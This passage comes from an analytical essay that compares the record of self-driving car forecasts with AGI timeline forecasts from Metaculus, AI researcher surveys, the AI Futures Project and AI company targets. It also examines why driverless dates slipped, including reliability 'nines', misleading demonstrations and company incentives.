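With 22 forecasts, the effective number of independent forecasts is 1.9 if the correlation between them is 0.5, and 1.2 if it is 0.8. Adding more forecasts barely helps, because the effective number cannot exceed 1 divided by the correlation, which is 2 when the correlation is 0.5.

The true correlation is unknown, but it was probably high. The companies were all trying to solve the same technical problem, faced the same regulators, and watched the same Google cars, and several relied on the same suppliers. Forecasters also copied each other. Agrawal and colleagues traced a hundred published dates back to far fewer originals. A similar problem affects Coibion and Gorodnichenko's work on inflation forecasts. Their basic regression assumes that forecasters' individual errors cancel out in the average, so it gives the wrong answer when everyone has misread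 the same signal.

Level 3 cars arrived close to schedule, self-driving taxis came sooner than Underwood's panel expected, and private Level 4 cars still haven't come. Because these results differed, someone estimating how often confident forecasts of a new technology turn out too early could reasonably count the episode as slightly more than one case, but certainly not as 22. Christiano's dozen lost bets also count as one case, because he would have won them all if Waymo had expanded three years faster.

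### Whether the late pessimism went too far

Crashes and closures could make people too gloomy, just as demonstrations could make them too hopeful. In *Getting it wrong on self-driving vehicles* (Crooked Timber, December 2021), a former optimist explained his mistake. He had taken the success of vehicles in the desert as a sign that computing had finally transformed transport, "when in fact only the easiest part of the problem was solved". He also admitted to wishful thinking, because he had never liked driving and was nearing an age when he might have to stop.

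He was right that a desert is easier than a city. But by then Waymo had been running a driverless service around Phoenix for more than a year, and it went on to grow quickly. Its paid rides rose from about 50,000 a week in May 2024 to more than 500,000 in 2026, according to UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities*, which relays a report by TechCrunch. Those who doubted that driverless taxis would spread even within chosen districts were too pessimistic, as was Rodney Brooks, who expected taxis without fixed pick-up points no earlier than 2032.

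Picking out Brooks's worst date, though, is as unfair as listing Musk's worst dates. A fairer check is whether forecasters as a group have begun to move their dates earlier again, as they should if they had overreacted. There is only thin evidence that they have. Between McKinsey's last two surveys, industry executives almost stopped pushing back their date for large-scale robotaxis, but they did not move it earlier. The Metaculus median for a Level 5 car may have moved ten months earlier, if the two readings are in the order they seem to be.

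The withdrawals of Ford and General Motors don't help to distinguish hype from ordinary revision, because a company can be right to leave a business it expects to succeed if it thinks a rival will take most of the market.

The uneven expansion gives careful pessimists some support. Waymo began opening its service to the public in Denver, San Diego and Tampa in September 2026 (Compton, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*, 2026). But in San Antonio it resumed rides only that month, after suspending them earlier in the year because of how its cars performed around floodwater (KSAT, *Waymo launches fully autonomous ride-hailing service in San Antonio*, 2026). Anyone who said in 2021 that bad weather and odd road conditions would still be stopping the cars five years later was correct. The growth of taxis in mapped districts has not yet tested the most pessimistic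 forecasts, which predict a car that can go anywhere only after 2050.

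## AGI forecasts since 2020, measured the same way

The forecasting site Metaculus has kept two questions about AGI open since 2020. Each shows the crowd's median date and the range of dates that holds the middle half of its probability. Carmakers almost never gave such a range. Surveys of AI researchers go back to 2016, and several well-known forecasters have published their own medians more than once. This record is much better than the one for self-driving cars, except that AGI forecasters are not all predicting the same event. Changing the definition of AGI can move the forecast date by more than any revision since 2020.

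### What counts as AGI

The easier Metaculus question, from January 2020, is when someone will announce a "weakly general" AI system. The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*, published shortly after GPT-4's release in March 2023, lists some of the tests. A single system has to solve the mathematics section of the SAT (an American college entrance exam) from a picture and explore all 24 rooms of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*.

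The harder question, from August 2020, is when the "first general AI system" will be devised. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy of the question on a play-money betting site, describes one of the tests. The system must reliably pass a two-hour Turing test in which human judges can send text, images and audio to try to expose it. It must also assemble a model car from instructions, so forecasts on this question are partly about robots.

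The 2016 survey by Grace and colleagues, which asked about truck drivers, was the first of four by the research group AI Impacts. The surveys mainly ask when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, but some respondents instead estimate when machines could take over every occupation. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the medians in the latest survey were 2042 for tasks and 2098 for occupations, and that the surveyors can't fully explain the gap. The two dates ought to be close, since an occupation is made up of tasks.

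Experienced forecasters are just as sensitive to the wording. Hadshar describes a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022 with 80 superforecasters, people with strong records on short-range questions. Their median date for an AI that could pass a two-hour Turing test and three other tests was 2060. In a survey soon afterwards, which defined AGI as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour or change the economy as much as that would, superforecasters gave only a 13% chance of AGI by 2070. Unlike the tournament, the survey offered no reward for accuracy, and more superforecasters answered it, but neither difference seems large enough to explain the gap.

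If the forecast date for AGI moves from 2060 to 2042, forecasters may have become more optimistic, or they may have been asked about a milestone that is easier to reach. The AGI forecasts need the same "exact event" column as the self-driving car forecasts, and lines on the chart should not connect forecasts that use different definitions.

### The crowd's dates for a general AI system

For the harder Metaculus question, Hadshar gives the October 2022 reading and The Decoder the ones on either side. Saved copies of Metaculus pages supply the others:

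| Reading | Median date | Middle half of the probability | Horizon (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2022 | Mid-2057 | Not reported | About 35 |
| 31 October 2022 | 2040 | Not reported | About 18 |
| Spring 2023 | October 2031 | Not reported | 8.5 |
| February 2025 | April 2030 | October 2026 – April 2038 | 5.1 |
| August 2025 | July 2032 | November 2027 – December 2041 | 6.9 |
| 30 October 2025 | June 2033 | October 2028 – June 2045 | 7.6 |
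| 20 June 2026 | February 2033 | March 2029 – June 2041 | 6.7 |
| 26 October 2026 | November 2030 | March 2028 – October 2036 | 4.0 |

The February 2025 copy of Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) may be somewhat older than its storage date. We can split the changes in horizon as we did for the carmakers:

| Period | Change in horizon | Due to the calendar | Due to revision |
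|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 to October 2026 | −13.6 | −4.0 | −9.6 |
| Spring 2022 to spring 2023 | −26.7 | −1.0 | −25.7 |
| Spring 2023 to February 2025 | −3.4 | −1.9 | −1.5 |
| February to October 2025 | +2.5 | −0.7 | +3.2 |
| October 2025 to October 2026 | −3.6 | −1.0 | −2.6 |

Over the four years from October 2022, about 70% of the fall in the AGI forecast horizon came from forecasters moving their predicted dates earlier. For driverless-car companies between 2012 and 2016, the share was a little under 40%, and most of the fall came from 2020 getting closer.

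The result depends heavily on the starting point, though, as it did for cars. Since GPT-4 appeared in spring 2023, the horizon has fallen by 4.5 years, but revision accounts for only 0.9 of them, because the crowd moved its date later and then earlier again. Nearly all the lasting revision took place in the year before GPT-4 appeared.

The median fell by about 17 years between spring and October 2022, before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November, so public excitement over ChatGPT cannot explain most of the fall. One team in the 2022 tournament attributed it to a series of new models, including the language model LaMDA and the image generators DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion.

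The Metaculus forecast for AGI moved later in 2025. In March, the 80,000 Hours review *Shrinking AGI timelines* reported that the average Metaculus estimate had gone from 50 years away to five in four years. The median was already near its earliest date. By August it had moved to July 2032, and at the end of October a link beside Anthony's (2020) easier question showed June 2033. The median had moved more than three years later in about eight months.

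For the next eight months the median barely moved. It was April 2033 in February 2026 and September 2032 in March, according to cached pages on Longterm Wiki, and February 2033 in June, according to Metaculus. We can therefore infer little from changes of about half a year in either direction. The drop to November 2030, shown on Metaculus on 26 October, is much larger. The range containing the middle half of the probability also narrowed over the year, from almost 17 years to eight and a half, so the crowd came to expect AGI sooner and became more certain of the date.

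New forecasters may account for part of these changes. Their number rose from 1,499 to 1,741 between the February and August 2025 copies. Metaculus gives recent forecasts more weight, so newcomers and people who update often can shift the median even if no one else changes their forecast. This problem was worse in the early years. When the median for the easier question dropped from 2042 to 2036 in the spring of 2022, the number of people forecasting it had grown by a quarter within a month.

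### Always two years away

The easier question looks more like the driverless record:

| Reading | Median date for weakly general AI | Horizon (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | 2050 | 30 |
| Second half of 2020 | 2032 | 12 |
| October 2021 | 2047 | 26 |
| Spring 2022, before the drop to 2036 | October 2042 | 20.5 |
| 31 October 2022 | 2028 | About 6 |
| Spring 2023 | January 2026 | 2.8 |
| December 2024 | December 2026 | 2.0 |
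| July 2025 | May 2027 | 1.8 |
| 20 June 2026 | June 2028 | 2.0 |
| 26 October 2026 | September 2027 | 0.9 |

The first few readings deserve little weight. About 20 people had made forecasts when the question opened, and within two years the median date fell by 18 years and then rose by 15.

The pattern is steadier from 2023. The December 2024 copy of Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* gives a median two years away, as does the list from June 2026. The predicted date therefore slipped by a year and a half in the year and a half between them. The July 2025 copy fits the same trend. Elon Musk's forecasts of full autonomy slipped in much the same way.

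A slip like this does not necessarily mean the forecast was wrong. If an event has a constant yearly chance of happening and a median arrival time of two years, there is about a one-in-three chance that it will not happen within 3.2 years, the time from spring 2023 to June 2026.

The date slipped even though AI systems improved faster than most people expected, most likely because of how the question is written. Someone has to put one system through a fixed set of tests and announce the result, and AI companies have little reason to spend effort on an old video game. The October 2026 list supports this explanation. In it, the crowd put a quarter of its probability on dates before 23 September 2026, which had already passed. Those forecasters either thought a system could already pass but nobody had shown it, or had not updated their forecasts for some time.

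The forecasts on the same list also seem to put superintelligence before the "first general AI system". The median wait from weakly general AI to superintelligence is 28 months. Adding that to September 2027, the median date for weakly general AI, gives January 2030, ten months before the median for the "first general AI system". Medians don't add up exactly, and only 357 people answered the question about the wait. But the mismatch suggests that some forecasters expect the robotics test, rather than intelligence, to delay the "first general AI system".

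### Researchers revised later than the crowd

The four AI Impacts surveys asked about every task in much the same words, so their medians make a cleaner series. The dates were 2061 in 2016, 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in December 2024:

| Period | Change in horizon | Due to the calendar | Due to revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 to 2022 | −8 | −6 | −2 |
| 2022 to 2023 | −13 | −1 | −12 |
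| 2023 to 2024 | −6 | −1 | −5 |

Over the whole period, the horizon fell from 45 years to 18. Revision accounts for 19 of those 27 years, about the same share as on Metaculus, and most of it again came in a single step. The researchers made that revision later than Metaculus forecasters did. Their 2022 survey still gave 2059, while Metaculus's date for the harder question fell from 2057 to 2040 that year.

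The median date for automating every occupation moved even further between the last two surveys, from 2116 to 2098. It is still 56 years later than the median date for tasks, so people can quote one median to argue that researchers expect AGI soon and the other to argue that they don't.

These surveys have serious limits. According to Portfolio, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses for the latest one and analysed 1,580 responses. It sampled people who had published at six leading venues in 2023, but the leading AI companies now publish less there, so the sample probably includes too few of their researchers. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, warns of a bias in the other direction, because AI researchers may have been optimistic about AI to begin with. The latest answers date from December 2024, although AI Impacts published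 them only in September 2026, so they can't show whether researchers also moved their dates later in 2025 and earlier in 2026.

The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel is more recent and predicts a later arrival. In April and May 2026, its median forecast for AGI was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, assuming AGI arrives before 2100. Panel members gave that a median chance of 80%, so an unconditional median would be later. In the 2022 tournament, the medians were 2046 for experts and 2060 for superforecasters. The 2026 panel used a harder definition of AGI, which requires AI to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, so the later expert median doesn't show that experts became more pessimistic.

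### Forecasters who changed direction twice

*A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) tracks individual forecasters, which avoids the distortion in group medians when a group's members change. The best-documented forecasters are at the AI Futures Project, a small research group that published *AI 2027* in April 2025. It describes a scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027.

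While the group was writing *AI 2027*, the median forecast of its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, moved from 2027 to 2028, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. The group kept 2027 because it was still his mode, the single most likely year. A mode usually comes before the median when a forecaster thinks the event might take much longer than expected. Other members of the team had medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

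The AI Futures Project then moved its dates later. Eli Lifland's median for AI that beats top experts at almost everything went from 2031 in April 2025 to 2033 in July, after corrections to the group's model. *AI Futures Model* (2025), a new version released that December, put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the old version did, largely because it assumed that partly automated work would speed up research less. *The Guardian* reported that a leading expert had delayed his timeline for the possible destruction of humanity. The AI Futures Project replied that such articles contained substantial errors.

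Four months later, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) reported a shift in the opposite direction in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*. Kokotajlo's median forecast for an "automated coder" had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. They define this as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software. Only about three months had passed between the two forecasts, so nearly all of the drop in the time remaining came from revising the forecast.

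Part of the change came from measurements. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, estimates the length of the tasks a system can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long they take people. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of this length's doubling time from 5.5 months to four. But he also lowered the task length he thought an automated coder would need to handle, from three years to one, because a new model had impressed him. With a doubling every four months, that judgment alone would bring the date about six months closer.

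On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) greatly shortened their timelines in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, after another small reduction in August. They now all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" some time in 2027, meaning that a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than employ the best human team without AI. In August, even Kokotajlo, the most optimistic of them about the speed of progress, gave a 50% chance of this happening by the end of 2028. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

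The main reason was a METR report on Anthropic, which makes Claude. METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice the historical rate, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the speed-up. Lifland and colleagues turned this into an AI-driven speed-up of 1.7 times. In their fastest model-based forecast, made less than three months earlier, a speed-up that large by November had less than a 4% chance. However, METR's range for the total speed-up was 1.3 to 3 times, and a value near the bottom of that range would be much less surprising.

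Other people also revised their forecasts after the same report. The blogger thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thinks a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 is somewhat less likely than not, and worries that some forecasters have overreacted. He also suspects that many are only now responding to evidence they should have used months earlier. If he is right, this is the same underreaction that Nordhaus found in economic forecasts. Paul Christiano, who lost his bet on driverless taxis, now thinks AI could take over within six to 12 months, according to thezvi.

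The milestone in these forecasts changed from an "intelligence explosion" to an automated coder and then to a superhuman researcher, so only changes to the forecast for the same milestone count as revisions. The November date also depends on nobody deliberately slowing AI development by much. If companies or governments do, the date can pass without the forecast having failed, so the record needs a column for such conditions.

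### What AI companies have promised

OpenAI's target dates most resemble those set by carmakers. In October 2025 it announced the goal of having an automated AI "research intern" by September 2026 and a full AI researcher by March 2028. On 6 September 2026 it said that, by its own measurements, it had reached the first goal. The intern is a system that, under human direction, can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. More than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully still needed human help.

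If we accept OpenAI's grading, it met its target on time, which almost no driverless-car company did. But outsiders cannot easily check what an AI system does inside OpenAI, whereas Waymo's riders could see whether anyone was in the driver's seat.

Anthropic has said it expects "powerful AI" by early 2027, a date that has not yet arrived. *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, by a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, put the chance of this at around 6%. He had to supply much of the definition himself because Anthropic's was too vague to test.

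Other dates forecast by companies have passed. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a website that grades well-known predictions, had settled five by September 2026 and marked four as missed. Musk had predicted that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had predicted that AI would write 90% of code by then, and OpenAI's Sam Altman had predicted that AI agents would join the workforce that year. The fourth miss was an old forecast that AI would soon make radiologists obsolete. The one correct prediction was that AI would achieve a gold-medal score at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad.

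A score of one in five looks as bad as the carmakers' record, but the site picks what it calls the loudest predictions, so its sample is biased in the same way as any list of famous failures. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, gives a more favourable assessment, finding that what company leaders said would happen in six months usually took between six and 18 months. Relative to the time forecast, that is not clearly better than the record of some driverless firms, such as Cruise, which took about five years instead of two. The AI leaders' delays were much shorter in absolute terms mainly because they were forecasting events they expected much sooner.

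### Setting like beside like

The temptation is to put the carmakers' 2020 next to Metaculus's 2030, but a company target and a crowd median are different kinds of claim. The table compares forecasts of the same kind:

| Kind of forecast | Driverless cars | AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Expert surveys | Level 5: 2030 in the 2014 survey, mostly after 2050 in 2023 | Every task: 2061 in 2016, 2042 in 2024 |
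| Crowd medians | Level 5: about 2030 in the recent readings, none from the boom | General AI system: 2040 in October 2022, November 2030 in October 2026 |
| One person over time | Musk, car whose owner can sleep: 2019–2020 in 2014, 2025 in 2025 | Kokotajlo, automated coder: late 2029, then mid-2028 |
| Company targets | Median near 2020 from 2013 to 2017, nearly all missed | OpenAI's intern on time by its own account, Anthropic's date still open |

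The car and AGI forecasts differ most in the surveys. Over nine years, car experts moved their date for Level 5 more than 20 years later, while AI researchers brought their date for AGI 19 years closer over eight. Different people answered the two car surveys, but the difference is too large for that alone to explain.

From 2023 onwards, the AGI crowd's forecasts most resemble the carmakers'. The crowd settled on dates around the early 2030s, and its horizon then shrank largely because time passed. In 2025 it moved its date later, as driverless forecasters did after 2017. The driverless dates kept slipping for years, but the AGI crowd moved its date earlier again within about a year, reversing most of the delay.

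Despite the recovery, AGI forecasts may still follow the same pattern as driverless-car forecasts. The crowd's horizon is now four years. The median driverless-car company's horizon was also four years in 2015, and three and a half in 2016, close to the height of the boom. Most carmakers changed or dropped their dates only when the deadline was a year or two away, and the main AGI dates are further away than that. At the same stage, the carmakers' dates also looked fairly steady.

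### Short-range forecasts that have come due

Forecasts with near deadlines allow an earlier check. Todd, who co-founded the careers charity 80,000 Hours, compared a set of them with results up to October 2026. Some were his own, made in August 2025 for the Forecasting Research Institute's panel:

| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
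| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of competitive programming problems | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most panel members) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most panel members) | 5.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

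Todd was more optimistic than most of the panel on the two benchmarks but was still far too cautious. He finds that superforecasters and the general public did worst, and AI experts did somewhat better. The Forecasting Research Institute says recent benchmark results suggest that its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. When forecasts of self-driving cars were wrong, they mostly overestimated progress.

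Mathematics may have produced the largest error. In the December 2024 AI Impacts survey, the median researcher did not expect AI to solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, until about 2054. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that in 2025 a quarter of the experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave AI about an 81% chance of solving one by 2040, while another quarter gave it only about 30%. Todd put the chance by December 2027 at 7%. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which is one of the Millennium Prize problems. Mathematicians are still checking it, which could take years, so it is too early to say that the survey forecast was wrong.

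Some forecasts were about right or too high. Most forecasters expected no large effect on employment or economic growth by now, and Todd agrees that there has been none. He thinks his own forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading AI companies by the end of 2026 may be too high.

*AI 2027*'s forecasts had mixed results. It expected the largest AI company to be earning at a rate of $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic's rate was about $65 billion. But *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) found in August that events overall had moved at only 70–90% of the scenario's pace, which left the world about two to five months behind it 16 months after publication. By November, Lifland and colleagues put the AI-driven speed-up of research five months ahead of the scenario. The August and November findings can both be true because the research speed-up is a single measure, and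 it rests on METR's rough estimate for one company.

The forecasts that AI progress exceeded are no more independent of each other than the carmakers' missed forecasts were. Todd explains that in early 2025 nobody knew whether the previous year's faster progress would last, and that he often picked a number halfway between the fast and slow trends. The fast trend continued and raised scores in both mathematics and coding, so these results count as little more than one case.

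Driverless technology also beat some short-range forecasts during its boom. In 2016 the Good Judgment crowd expected both Tesla's highway-exit software and California's law on autonomous vehicles to arrive later than they did. Neither did much to bring about a car that could drive itself anywhere (Level 5). Benchmark scores are better evidence about AGI than a state law was about Level 5, because they measure some of the abilities AGI would need, but they leave out others, including the robotics in the harder Metaculus question.

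The 2016 survey of AI researchers covered both sorts of ability, and Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compares its narrower forecasts with what happened. The researchers expected AI to write simple sorting programs in Python by 2026, and it could by 2021. AI could give good answers to questions with no definite correct answer in 2022, four years earlier than they expected. But they also expected machines to fold laundry as well as the best humans by about 2021, and no machine could by then. Their median date for a machine that can do a truck driver's job is 2027, which is next year.

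## Why the driverless dates slipped, and whether the same causes act on AGI forecasts

Whether AGI dates are likely to slip as the driverless dates did depends on what delayed the cars. People who built or studied the cars mostly blame four things: the difficulty of making them reliable enough, demonstrations that looked like finished products, the rewards for announcing an early date, and non-engineering obstacles such as regulation and the pandemic. Some evidence supports each of these, but they don't apply equally well to AGI.

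### The work left after 99%

Andrej Karpathy led Tesla's AI work on self-driving from 2017 to 2022. In October 2025 he described that work to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel as a "march of nines". A car that works 90% of the time has one nine, and a car that works 99% of the time has two. He said each nine takes as much work as the one before, although it removes only a tenth as many failures.

Suppose a car completes 99% of its trips without a serious mistake and has to reach 99.999%. The table assumes an average trip of ten miles. The last column gives the number of test trips that must all be free of serious mistakes before a company can be 95% confident that the car is that reliable. This number is about three divided by the failure rate.

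| Trips without a serious mistake | Miles between mistakes | Share of the work done | Perfect test trips needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100 | 20% | About 30 |
| 99% | 1,000 | 40% | 300 |
| 99.9% | 10,000 | 60% | 3,000 |
| 99.99% | 100,000 | 80% | 30,000 |
| 99.999% | 1,000,000 | 100% | 300,000 |

Patel estimates that human drivers make about one mistake every 400,000 miles, which falls between the last two rows. The car at 99% already seems nearly finished, because someone who commuted in it for a month would have about a two-in-three chance of seeing nothing go wrong, but 60% of the work would remain. Karpathy wasn't sure whether his team had got through two or three nines in five years. At that pace, the last three nines would take between five and seven and a half years.

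The same arithmetic can produce a date that slips again and again. Suppose the car took two years to go from 90% to 99%. A forecaster who extends that gain in a straight line will expect the last percentage point to take less than three months. But if each additional nine takes two years, the car needs six years to reach 99.999%. Two years later, with the car at 99.9%, the forecaster using the same method will again expect to be less than three months away. Elon Musk's forecasts since 2018, most of them about a year ahead or less, follow much the same pattern.

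Karpathy's rule is only a rule of thumb, and the real cost of each nine may rise. Perrone (2024), in *A Comprehensive Mathematical and System-Level Analysis of Autonomous Vehicle Timelines*, borrows a model that engineers developed for military equipment:

failure rate = a × (miles driven)^(−b)

If b is 0.5, each tenfold cut in the failure rate takes a hundred times as many miles in total. If b is 0.3, it takes about two thousand times as many. Perrone, who runs an autonomous-vehicle company, assumed these values and did not fit them to any fleet's record. With b at 0.5 and the starting failure rate in his example, a fleet that had driven 270 million miles would still kill someone about every 800,000 miles. Waymo's record over that distance is far better, so his figures are much too pessimistic for taxis in mapped districts.

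Waymo's remaining failures fit Karpathy's account, because they involve closed freeway lanes, school buses and floodwater, which a car rarely encounters on any one trip. Vincent Vanhoucke, a Waymo engineer, said in 2025 that something a driver might see once in a lifetime happens to the company's cars every week or every month.

Karpathy thinks serious software has the same problem, because one mistake can expose the personal data of millions of people. Patel added that an AI produces code constantly, so if it made one disastrous mistake in the amount of work a human does in seven years, disasters would happen much more often than every seven years. Long tasks also need reliability, even when no single error is dangerous. A system that gets each step right 99% of the time and can't correct its mistakes will finish a 100-step task only 37% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it will finish 90%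 of the time.

Paul Christiano, who lost his bets on driverless taxis, thinks people have concluded too much from one example. He argues that driving depends unusually heavily on vigilance, because most minutes are easy and the driver mainly has to avoid mistakes in the rare hard ones. Software engineers, by contrast, can write tests and check their work before anyone uses it. He also argues that in most jobs, exceptional moments matter more as opportunities than as risks of a terrible mistake. But he accepts that the gap between "pretty good" and "actually good enough" is much bigger than academic benchmarks suggest, and says he underestimated it.

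METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives a rough idea of how much shorter tasks must be for an AI system to complete them more reliably. It reports two task lengths for each system: the 50% time horizon, at which the system should succeed half the time, and the 80% horizon, at which it should succeed four times in five. In spring 2026, METR put the 50% horizon of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, at 16 hours or more. The best 80% horizon was about three hours as of April. If both figures describe the same model or two similar ones, requiring 80% success rather than 50% shortened the task at least fivefold.

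Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains that METR reads its horizons from a curve fitted to each model's results, usually from about eight attempts at each task:

log(p / (1 − p)) = k × log(50% horizon / task length)

Here p is the chance of success. Horizons of 16 and three hours imply that k is about 0.83, and the curve then gives the lengths for stricter requirements:

| Success required | Task length |
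|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours |
| 80% | 3 hours |
| 99% | About 4 minutes |
| 99.9% | About 14 seconds |

The last two rows are extrapolations, and METR's set of tasks is too small to confirm them. A few badly designed tasks would hide the difference between 99% and 99.9%. But the curve follows the same pattern as Karpathy's rule. Beyond 99%, each additional nine of reliability shortens the tasks AI can complete about sixteenfold, or by four halvings. If horizons double every four months, as Daniel Kokotajlo now assumes, AI needs about 16 months to gain each nine at a fixed task length, compared with the 20 to 30 months Karpathy's team needed.

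On these figures, AI that completes a task half the time today would complete it 99% of the time in about two years and eight months. An AGI forecast based on 50% horizons could easily be too early by that much if the work needs 99% reliability and nobody checks the results. The delay would reach decades only if the work required a failure rate orders of magnitude below 1%, or if the horizons doubled more slowly.

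Karpathy's experience since the interview supports Christiano on one point. In October 2025 he said AI agents "just don't work". The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes "mostly in English"* (2026) reports that agents did about 20% of his coding in November and 80% in December. By February he was calling them reliable, according to The Decoder's *Andrej Karpathy says programming is "unrecognizable" now that AI agents actually work* (2026). He still advised programmers to "watch them like a hawk", because agents make wrong assumptions and build on them without checking.

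Like Tesla's supervised software, coding agents became useful long before anyone could safely leave them unsupervised. But a driver has to watch the road for the whole trip, while a programmer can often review in a few minutes what an agent spent half an hour writing. Imperfect AI can therefore take over a large share of the work in jobs where its output is quick to check, although AGI, on most definitions, would have to work without a reviewer.

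### Demonstrations and products

In about 2014, Karpathy rode around Palo Alto in one of Google's cars. The drive was perfect, and he thought the product was very close. People had also been impressed by much older demonstrations. Brooks recalls hearing the engineer Ernst Dickmanns announce in 1987 that his vehicle had driven itself on a freeway outside Munich at 90 kilometres an hour. General Motors exhibited a vision of automated highways in 1939. The technology researcher Jameson Wetmore, whom Agrawal and colleagues quote, found that at every point in the previous 50 years somebody had said autonomous vehicles were about 20 years away.

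A perfect demonstration is weak evidence of a finished product, because a mediocre system will usually give one too. A car that succeeds on 99% of trips and one that succeeds on 99.999% will both almost certainly complete a single ride. One successful ride therefore favours the better car by odds of only 1.01 to 1, and a hundred in a row favour it by less than 3 to 1. Those hundred rides do rule out a car that fails half the time, so people in 2014 were right to learn something from demonstrations. But they could not learn how much more reliable the cars still had to become. A company could also choose an easy route for its demonstration.

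Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, describes four fallacies that lead people to make overconfident forecasts from impressive results. One is treating success at a narrow task as a first step towards general intelligence. She cites an old joke that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon. The Crooked Timber writer made a similar mistake in taking the desert races as a sign that computers had transformed transport.

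Another fallacy is to assume that what people find easy will be easy for machines. In 2016 the AI researcher Andrew Ng said that AI could probably automate, now or in the near future, any mental task that takes a typical person less than a second of thought. Driving consists largely of judgments that quick, so his rule implied that driverless cars were near. Mitchell argues that such judgments seem easy only because people aren't aware of how much their brains do to make them.

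She also warns that researchers call a program's function "understanding", or call a test "reading comprehension", and then take the program's results as proof of the ability in the name. A program can sometimes pass such a test by exploiting statistical patterns in it, without having the ability. The name "Full Self-Driving", which Tesla gave to software that needs a supervisor, can cause the same confusion. The last fallacy she describes is the belief that intelligence is entirely in the brain, so that a machine could have it without a body.

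In 2021, Mitchell listed self-driving cars, housekeeping robots and conversational companions as technologies that had turned out harder than expected. Five years later, machines converse fluently, drive in a few dozen cities and still do little housework, so the tasks that people find easy have not all been equally hard to automate. The four fallacies she describes are bad reasons for predicting an early date, but a forecaster can avoid all of them and still predict one.

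Benchmarks play the role in AI that demonstrations played in self-driving, and good scores on tidy tasks may hide weakness on messy ones. Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, calls the nature of this gap one of the four biggest unresolved questions in AGI forecasting. The best attempts to measure it are unusual experiments in which researchers have put AI in charge of simulated vending machines, set a group of agents to organise live events, and left AI managers to handle the staff, suppliers and government paperwork of a real café and a real shop. Wiblin reports that models still struggle with complex work of this kind.

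AI companies, however, have customers as well as demonstrations. In 2014 outsiders had to judge Google's car from a few rides, but anyone can now try a language model on problems its developer did not choose, and OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue had reached a rate of $100 billion a year by July 2026. Karpathy says demonstrations leave him "extremely unimpressed", though he rates those that people can interact with somewhat higher. Revenue shows that present systems are useful, but not how close they are to AGI, just as sales of Tesla's supervised software didn't show how close it was to Level 5. Revenue growth is no safer a guide. Wiblin notes that if Anthropic's mid-2026 growth trend continued, its revenue would equal the output of the whole world in 2028.

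Patel gave Karpathy another reason to expect a shorter gap between demonstration and product. He suggested that developers spent much of the decade after 2014 on basic perception and on giving cars enough common sense to handle new situations, such as a person waving traffic down a different road. Today's models already have much of that, so using them in a new field might be like taking a working robotaxi to a new city, which is hard but doesn't take ten years. Karpathy agreed that the models are more general than car software but questioned how much they can do without further work. The coding agents' rapid improvement two months later is some evidence for Patel's view, though AI companies have worked harder on coding than on any other field.

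### What a company gains from an early date

A carmaker that announced in 2016 that it would have a driverless car by 2020 could immediately use the date to attract investors and engineers. If it missed the date, it would face the consequences four years later, if at all. Mark Fields promised Ford's car for 2021 and lost his job in 2017, four years before it was due. Investors sued Tesla over its dates, but a judge dismissed the case.

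Agrawal and colleagues offer two explanations for why companies gave earlier dates than researchers and officials. One is that financial interest biased the companies, intentionally or not. The other is that outsiders had no current data on the technology and relied on the history of earlier inventions. The companies weren't more accurate than the outsiders, as they should have been if the second explanation were the main reason. Incentives can't explain most of the error either, because researchers with nothing to sell expected Level 4 cars about as soon as the companies did, and Metaculus forecasters were more optimistic than people in the industry.

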